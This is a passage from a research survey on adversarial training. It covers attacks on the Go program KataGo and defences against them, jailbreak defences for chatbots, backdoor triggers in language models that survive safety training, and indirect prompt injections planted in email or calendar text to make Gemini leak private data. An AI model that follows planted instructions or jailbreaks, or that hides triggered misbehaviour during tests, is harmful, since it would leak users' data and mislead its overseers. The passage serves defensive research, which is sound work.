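The program recorded each counterexample's settings and other details, such as the car model, in an error table. The researchers then looked for settings that often occurred together. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. In another set, the most common cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all with unusual designs.

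When the researchers restricted the generator to settings that the error table had linked to failures, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 from random settings.

They then compared several ways of adding images to the training set. The usual kind of augmentation cropped, flipped or blurred half of the original images, so it involved 750 images, the same number as the main sets of counterexamples. The test images were a mixture of other counterexamples to the original detector:

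| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| 750 by ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples, random settings | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, evenly spread settings | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 250 images guided by the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The 250 guided images, chosen by the apparent cause of failure, worked almost as well as 750 counterexamples from random settings. Spreading the settings evenly, which makes the images more varied, gave the highest precision but took about three times as long per counterexample as random search.

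Some of the advantage over ordinary augmentation may have come from having more scenes. Cropping and blurring reuse old scenes, while the counterexamples contain new combinations of cars and backgrounds, and the researchers did not try adding 750 new scenes without selecting for failure. All the images came from the same generator, which pasted 36 car models onto 35 backgrounds, so the gain could be different on real photographs.

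The team repeated the loop, keeping all the counterexamples it had added and testing several amounts of new ones in each round. Collecting the first set took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The team stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98% or higher throughout.

Performance on earlier failures was less stable. The best detector after two rounds had a precision of 86.5% on held-out counterexamples from the first round. The team tried adding four different amounts of third-round counterexamples to that detector's training set, and this precision fell each time, to between 71.1% and 83.8%.

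## Go programs: known losing positions against a live opponent

In Go, a program can search for another program's weaknesses by playing against it. Researchers have tested KataGo this way since 2022, when it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. KataGo plays better than any human, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that a novice can beat. Its developer and a research team each tried to remove this weakness through training. Both defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers beat both.

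### How a weak opponent beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

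KataGo's neural network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. Given a position, it estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program then searches by trying the promising moves, playing on from them and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. With 64 visits, a KataGo network from 2023 already played above human level.

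In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

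The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to forbid such passes. They then ran the same attack on the repaired program and found a second, more serious weakness.

The second attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of connected stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this took more than 100 moves. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but it misjudges the danger until it is too late and loses the whole ring.

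This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. More search lowers the attacker's win rate only slowly, probably because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. Human experts have copied the ring strategy by hand and consistently beaten several superhuman programs with it.

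### Why Go should favour the defender

Tseng and colleagues chose Go to test defences because it looked like an easy case. An attacker can only make legal moves, at most 362 per turn counting a pass, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel at once. Winning is a clear goal. There is also no inherent trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for some classification problems, because a perfect Go player would be hard for both weak and strong opponents to beat. The first weakness to fix was also clear, since people can explain to a beginner how to defend against the ring attack.

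Self-play resembles adversarial training because KataGo always faces an opponent as strong as its current self. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo can still be exploited because ring-shaped groups are very rare in its games against itself, so the network had little chance to learn to evaluate them.

### Starting games from known losing positions

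David Wu, KataGo's developer, began the first defence in December 2022. He wrote a set of positions based on the ring attack and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. He added more ring positions as Go players found them online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The set contains only starting positions, and KataGo plays each game out from there, so the moves and the result always come from the current network.

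Training KataGo on known losing positions worked well against the original attacker. KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. The original attacker never beat it, but two new ones did. One of these started its training from the May 2023 attacker, built another kind of ring, and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

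The other attacker started from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to make rings, and found a different weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but the rules forbid that move here because it would repeat an earlier position. A group that had seemed dead then survives, and KataGo loses. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse against more search. One of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network was given the information needed to avoid the mistake.

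In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues again took the May 2023 attacker and trained it against the new network, this time for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip). The resulting attacker builds larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo had received about 8,000 GPU-days of training since December, although most of that was ordinary self-play.

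### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence responded to attacks as other people found them. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues searched for the attacks themselves, in a form of repeated fine-tuning on counterexamples. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
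2. Train the attacker against a fixed copy of the new defender.

They chose the 18% after trying different mixtures. The defender learns only from its own moves, so about 10% of its training data came from games against the attacker. When the share was 20% or more, KataGo's general strength often fell sharply. When it was 5% or less, KataGo took longer to learn to beat the attacker.

With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. It also usually beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues think it probably helped that the training data still included games from every previous round, which they had not planned. But the defenders rarely won every game against these weak players.

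The ninth attacker trained against the finished defender, which received no further training in response. The attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the defender had used no more than 512 visits during the attacker's training.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had no access to the defenders from the earlier rounds. They started it from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, but this time it learned to exploit rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. The table compares these results with those for the first defence. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's, using Tseng and colleagues' estimates:

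| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023, stored positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, stored positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, stored positions | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
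| May 2024, more stored positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, more stored positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

The nine rounds gave real protection when KataGo searched deeply, but little when it did not. After 500 GPU-days, the new attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. This was less training than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit the undefended program.

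The 5% figure makes the defence look worse than it was, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's training before the defence began. The nine rounds, together with the original attacker they started from, took about 6,600 GPU-days. The new attacker still took only about a fifth as much, 1,401 GPU-days.

The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network that training started from won 66% of its games against the final defender when both sides used 4,096 visits. So a network can lose general strength in training even when the task doesn't require it. The games against attackers may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play features to simplify the experiment.

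### Why neither defence taught the general idea

All nine attackers exploited rings, but in different ways. The second left a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth first claimed an area of their own, then let KataGo enter it and cut off a small group at the edge. The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. A person would see all of these as the same trick, and the defense is to capture the inner group before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned about one kind of ring did not carry over smoothly to the others.

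Wu offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview. An eye protects a group only if the opponent cannot eventually force the group's owner to fill it. Players usually judge this by the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent controls two or more, the eye is probably false. This rule can fail for a ring of stones. The stones also connect the long way round, so two eyes that look false may keep the group alive. A network trained on almost no rings applies the usual pattern and gets the wrong answer.

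This can fool people too, but Wu says they usually understand the exception after a few examples. A network seems to need examples of many separate combinations, such as different eye sizes, different numbers of empty points around each group, and fights among three or four groups at once. As with an image's perturbation set, there are far too many to store.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack, considers whether KataGo almost has the right concept, with one or two faults that more training could remove, or misjudges so many kinds of position that a new attacker will always find another. Later results fit the second possibility better, since every defended network lost to a new attacker.

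Some results suggest broader learning, though. The ring attacker that beat the December 2023 network made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left it fewer options. KataGo also learned to resist that attacker faster than it had learned to resist the original one.

### Changing the network's design

Another possible cause was the network's design. KataGo then used a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method would fail on large groups.

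To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from the whole board in a single layer. The program learned only from games against itself and reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. They then trained the original ring attacker against it for about 400 more GPU-days, and the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even without that extra training, the attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it is a very weak player and had never played against a transformer.

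The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design. But the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The design may still affect how severe the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the original ring attacker than a purely convolutional network did. That test used an existing attacker, so an attacker trained against the mixed network might win more often.

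Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the most likely cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same strengths and weaknesses as the program, so training rarely explores unusual positions. The program therefore gets little practice defending rings if it hasn't learned to attack them.

### More rounds or more varied attackers

Defending against a known attack takes little computation. The fourth attacker took 1,195 GPU-days to train, and the next defender learned to beat it in 12. Over all nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

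Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. With their current method, training an attacker takes about 570 GPU-days on average. Nobody knows whether another hundred attackers would be enough, but training them would take about 57,000 GPU-days, twice the computation used to train the final defender, including all of KataGo's earlier training.

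More rounds would also help less if the attackers are weak or too similar. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers won few games against their own defenders once KataGo used 16 or more visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these attackers got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked, and are unsure how much a defender learns from such weak opponents. Once an attacker can win by exploiting one weakness, training gives it no extra reward for finding a second.

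Starting attackers' training from different points may produce more variety, but not reliably. Training from the early version of the original attacker produced the gift attack in one experiment and another ring attack in the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to train varied attackers, or training a population of players with different strategies, an approach some developers have since adapted for language models. They also suggest updating the defender while it is in use, so it can respond as an attacker learns. They did not test these ideas on KataGo.

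### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu has kept adding positions by hand. In the March 2026 interview, he said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because the network can still misjudge a position with a large enough ring and the right combination of other features.

KataGo lost a well-publicised match that summer to Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, who won two games to one with a two-stone advantage in each game, worth about 18 points. KataGo was playing without some of its settings for handicap games, which may have made it less aggressive. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that the ring attack played no part in the loss, and that its obvious versions no longer work because KataGo has trained on them. He expects KataGo to have many other weaknesses that are harder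 for people to understand.

Morse's view fits the earlier results, in which each defended network resisted the attacks it had trained on. We can infer less from it about how today's KataGo would do against a newly trained attacker, because the latest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

KataGo's design has also changed since then. In 2026, Wu released a transformer network for it. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the game-review website AI Sensei, the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement does not mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' result does not settle how vulnerable the new network is, because the transformer they trained was much weaker. Their result is still a good reason to train a new attacker against the new network before assuming that the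 weakness has gone.

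## Chatbots and harmful requests: fixed attack sets against self-play

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. It may hide the request in a story, encode it in a cipher, approach it gradually over a long conversation, or add a string of characters that a program has chosen. Each jailbreak is a counterexample to the claim that the model refuses such requests.

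A model could pass every jailbreak test by refusing all requests, so researchers also have to measure how often a defended model refuses harmless ones.

### Why searching over text is slow

PGD works on images because it can change pixels slightly. It can't do this with text, which a language model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), so an attacker can only swap one token for another. If the list has 32,000 tokens and the attacker may add 20 of them to a prompt, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible additions.

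The best-known automatic attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest token swaps, then has to run the model on many of them to see which ones help. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks and defences for language models, introduced R2D2, which runs a shortened version of this search during training. R2D2 saves computation by updating each attack only every few training steps, so some attacks are slightly out of date.

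R2D2 was still very slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that one adversarial example took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. A single weight update took about 26 minutes.

The resulting model resisted GCG better than any other at the time, but it had partly learned to recognise a style of writing. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Harmful requests could also get through if they were worded politely. The original evaluation missed this because it used the model's normal chat format to test safety, but not to test most of its general abilities.

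### A model that attacks itself

Instead of searching for each attack token by token, researchers can train a language model to write whole prompts. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely, and it doesn't need a gradient through the text. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats these steps:

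1. The attacker receives a request. If the request is harmful, the attacker tries to disguise it. If it is harmless, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious.
2. The defender reads the new prompt and replies. Both roles reason in writing first, but neither sees the other's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
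4. Training updates the model on the rewards for both roles, and the next round uses the new weights.

The main reward has two parts. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the reverse. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

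| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless prompts make refusing everything a poor strategy. Both roles also get smaller rewards for using the right format, and the attacker gets one for keeping the intent of the original request. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, so it also practises on ordinary wording.

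Self-RedTeam is a form of adversarial training, because the current model generates the attacks throughout training. Its search is weaker than PGD's in one way, because the attacker writes each prompt without refining it.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender replies safely to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof uses a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one.

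Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe reply. An attacker could send only that prompt and reduce the defender's average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score is −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Here "safe" means that the judge labels a response safe, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those labels. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. Most importantly, it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Idealised self-play has a similar guarantee in Go, but new attackers still beat KataGo.

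A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee, but is useless. To exclude it, Liu and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the defender may not refuse harmless requests, and argue that the same proof applies. But the proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which this version forbids. The proof would also need the assumption that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

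### Self-play against a fixed set

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models only as defenders, using the same reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. They ran both methods with and without 30,000 extra examples of ordinary helpful answers generated by the original model.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with about 14 billion weights. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates on collections of jailbreaks. The fourth is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered. The last is how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length:

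| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed set | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed set, extra data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, extra data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

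With the extra data, self-play reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 13 points more than fixed-set training did. It gave no advantage on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to act as if it had no rules. The two methods were also within a point of each other on DAN for the three smaller models that had ordinary safety training. Self-play left 3.1% of harmless prompts unanswered, compared with 1.2% for fixed-set training.

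The extra data restored the quality of ordinary answers but made the self-play model easier to attack. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added clean images to adversarial training.

The benefit of self-play also varied between models. With the extra data, its advantage on WildJailbreak was about eight points for Qwen2.5-7B and under five for Llama-3.1-8B.

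This comparison does not isolate the benefit of new attacks. The fixed set appears to have contained the original requests undisguised, so some of self-play's advantage may come from training on disguised requests at all. Self-play also trained on 50% more examples. A stored set of jailbreaks from an earlier attacker would make a better comparison.

The evidence is clearer that a changing defender leads to more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. In a sample of about 250 of its prompts, 86% relied mainly on one tactic, placing the request in a detailed context. No single tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's prompts.

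Self-play made the model more resistant to attacks that adapt to its replies, but these tests compared it only with the original model. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before self-play and 10.8% after. An attack spread over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Neither test used a new attacker trained against the finished defender, which is how Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo.

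Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than fixed-set training, roughly in line with the extra examples it used. When both methods used the extra examples, self-play took no longer on Llama-3.1-8B and about 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. So searching for attacks throughout training can be practical for chatbots if the model learns to write attacks instead of solving a new search problem for each one.

### Searching inside the model

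A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change slightly, so gradient methods like PGD work on them. In continuous adversarial training, Xhonneux and colleagues take ten gradient steps to find a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely. They then update the weights to lower

−log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful answer | x + δ)

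where x is the prompt. The first term makes a refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

A weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes, and training as a whole took about 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Training on the altered embeddings often helped against real prompts, even though the embeddings need not match any real words. PAIR succeeded on 10% of harmful requests against a Zephyr model trained this way, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. Training another model without the search for δ did not make it more robust.

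However, PAIR still often worked against two of the other models, and the tests used only 40 harmful requests. Researchers have since tried mixing in some real text attacks, which improves results with a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still cites the heavy computation needed to search over text as the reason for working with embeddings.

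Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the network, to the activations that pass between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined it with changes to the embeddings. On Llama 2, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. On Llama 3, attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it succeeded 6.8% of the time after this training, compared with 48.8% for the original model and 13.5% after refusal training without a search.

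Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 99.8% of their harmless requests after latent adversarial training. But when Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look unsafe, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

The same Llama model still answered 82.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. As with R2D2, a model can seem useful on harmless requests written in one style and refuse nearly all of those written in another. Latent training also has many settings, including which layers to change and by how much, so a better-tuned version might refuse less.

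### Matching activations on stored attacks

Training on a stored set of attacks can also protect a model against new ones if the training uses the set well. A model often refuses a plainly worded harmful request but answers a disguised version of it. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) train the model to treat the disguised request like the plain one, instead of teaching it a new refusal for each disguise.

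They collected about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests for each model. In a pair, the two prompts usually share only their last few tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At those positions, training reduces the difference

the sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

where h is the list of activations at one layer and token. The original model's activations stay fixed as the target. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages other changes.

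This is fine-tuning on counterexamples, with no search during training. Shah and colleagues compared it with a method that uses the same pairs but trains the model to copy the original model's full written reply to the plain request. They tested five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The fixed attacks were stored jailbreaks for other harmful requests. For the adaptive test, they trained a new attacker against each defended model:

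| Model | Fixed: original | Fixed: activations | Fixed: replies | Adaptive: original | Adaptive: activations | Adaptive: replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

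Matching activations almost completely stopped the adaptive attacker on three models. On Phi-4-reasoning, copying replies did slightly better than matching activations against the fixed attacks but much worse against the adaptive attacker, so the fixed attacks gave a misleading ranking of the two methods.

Another experiment suggests why matching activations works better. The team replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that led towards a harmful answer. Models trained to match activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained to copy replies lost their protection. Matching activations seems to determine the refusal before the reasoning starts, so bad reasoning is less likely to undo it.

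These are strong results for such a small stored set, but the adaptive attacker was limited. It was a model with 7 billion weights that trained on 15 harmful requests and then had 40 attempts at each. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the defended model's gradients. The same method was also much weaker against adaptive attacks hidden in documents, which succeeded in 37% to 96% of cases.

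The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 3 to 8 points. MMLU is a poor test for needless refusals, as the R2D2 model showed, so the full loss of usefulness could be larger.

### Patching jailbreaks as they appear

Developers can also accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to block each kind soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies. They trained a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt before the chatbot does:

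1. Take one successful example of each strategy.
2. Ask a language model to write 1,000 similar jailbreaks for each strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the guard on these and on harmless prompts.
4. Set its threshold so that it blocks about as many prompts as before.

Averaged over three chatbots, this reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold, and of unseen variants more than 15-fold. For example, the guard was trained on a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, then tested on Morse code. Without the generated examples, attacks in the combined tests succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

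Fine-tuning a guard leaves the chatbot's own weights unchanged, so it can't damage the chatbot's other abilities. The guard can still block harmless prompts, but Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning made this only slightly more common.

The experiment tested new versions of known strategies, so it does not show how well the guard would stop a completely new strategy. Developers also have to notice a jailbreak before they can patch it. Peng and colleagues therefore think the approach is more suitable when a single failure does little harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways around it.

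Separate monitors are now in commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that Google DeepMind uses such monitors partly because training a model to refuse is not robust enough. Its probes are small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, so the team developed new ones. A probe that passed about 8% of cases to a larger model made fewer errors than either did alone. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

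### When the search cannot find the trigger

All these defences depend on finding at least some examples of the failure. A planted trigger, or backdoor, can make that nearly impossible. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case. Someone trains a model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but in some of the training examples an odd phrase comes before the question and the model learns to agree with the user instead. Ordinary tests do not reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

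In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024, and then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive several kinds of training, including training on failures that testers had provoked. In some instances, that training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

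The capital-city model shows how this could happen. Suppose it also agrees with wrong answers after phrases that resemble the trigger. A tester finds some of these phrases and fine-tunes the model to answer correctly after them. The new data fit a model that never misbehaves and a model that misbehaves only after the exact trigger equally well.

The result shows that a falling failure rate can be misleading if the search never reaches the real trigger. The researchers planted the triggers deliberately, so the result is not evidence that models develop them on their own. It also does not show that training on failures usually makes a trigger more precise.

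Sheshadri and colleagues later tried to remove triggers from five models without training on the real triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, mostly failed and made the planted behaviour stronger in one model. Adding latent adversarial training worked much better. In another model, the average safety score for prompts containing the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with ordinary fine-tuning alone, and to 2.5 with latent adversarial training added. It scored about 4 on prompts without the trigger.

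A latent search may succeed here because it can activate the harmful behaviour directly, without finding the words that normally trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues found, but they tested different triggers and different models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights. They also knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like, whereas a developer searching for an unknown fault would not.

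## Assistants and prompt injection: Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.6

An AI assistant that reads email, opens files and browses the web takes in a lot of text its user did not write. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that text, hoping the assistant will follow them. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest email, and that email might contain instructions to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

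This kind of injection is indirect, because the attacker never talks to the assistant. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the rules set by the company that runs the assistant. Both can work because a language model receives those rules, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and does not reliably separate instructions from information.

In prompt injection, a counterexample is a planted text that makes the assistant do what the attacker wants. The assistant should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Refusing is rarely right, since the user asked for something harmless. A good test therefore measures both whether the assistant ignores the instruction and whether it finishes the task.

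### Google's stored attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injections. In the tests, Gemini had a simulated conversation containing a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The attacker could write one email or calendar invitation but could not see the conversation. The attack succeeded if Gemini then emailed the detail to the attacker or copied it into the shared calendar event. The same planted text had to work in many different conversations.

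The team used three automatic attacks. TAP and Actor Critic write planted texts in ordinary language and improve them using the model's responses. Beam Search looks for strings of tokens that can look random to a person. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

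They built the training set for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. Generate a wide range of conversations, with different tools, requests and private details.
2. Run the automatic attacks, then use their results to generate many thousands more planted texts that fool the model.
3. For each success, have the model answer again with a warning in its prompt. Keep only answers that ignore the planted instruction and do what the user asked.

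The team then fine-tuned the model to give these safe answers. This is fine-tuning on counterexamples, because the search for attacks came before the training. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model on attacks, but describe this only briefly.

On old attacks, the result looked very good. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks made against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training set. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the three automatic attacks again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5:

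| Scenario | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose whichever method works best, and on the calendar task the best method still succeeded almost every time. The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Protection against Beam Search carried over completely to the calendar, but protection against TAP hardly did.

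Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in twelve published defences, which their adaptive attacks got past.

Greater ability may also have made Gemini 2.5 easier to fool with ordinary language. The team had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and had not seen robustness improve along with general ability. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they were also better at following instructions planted by attackers.

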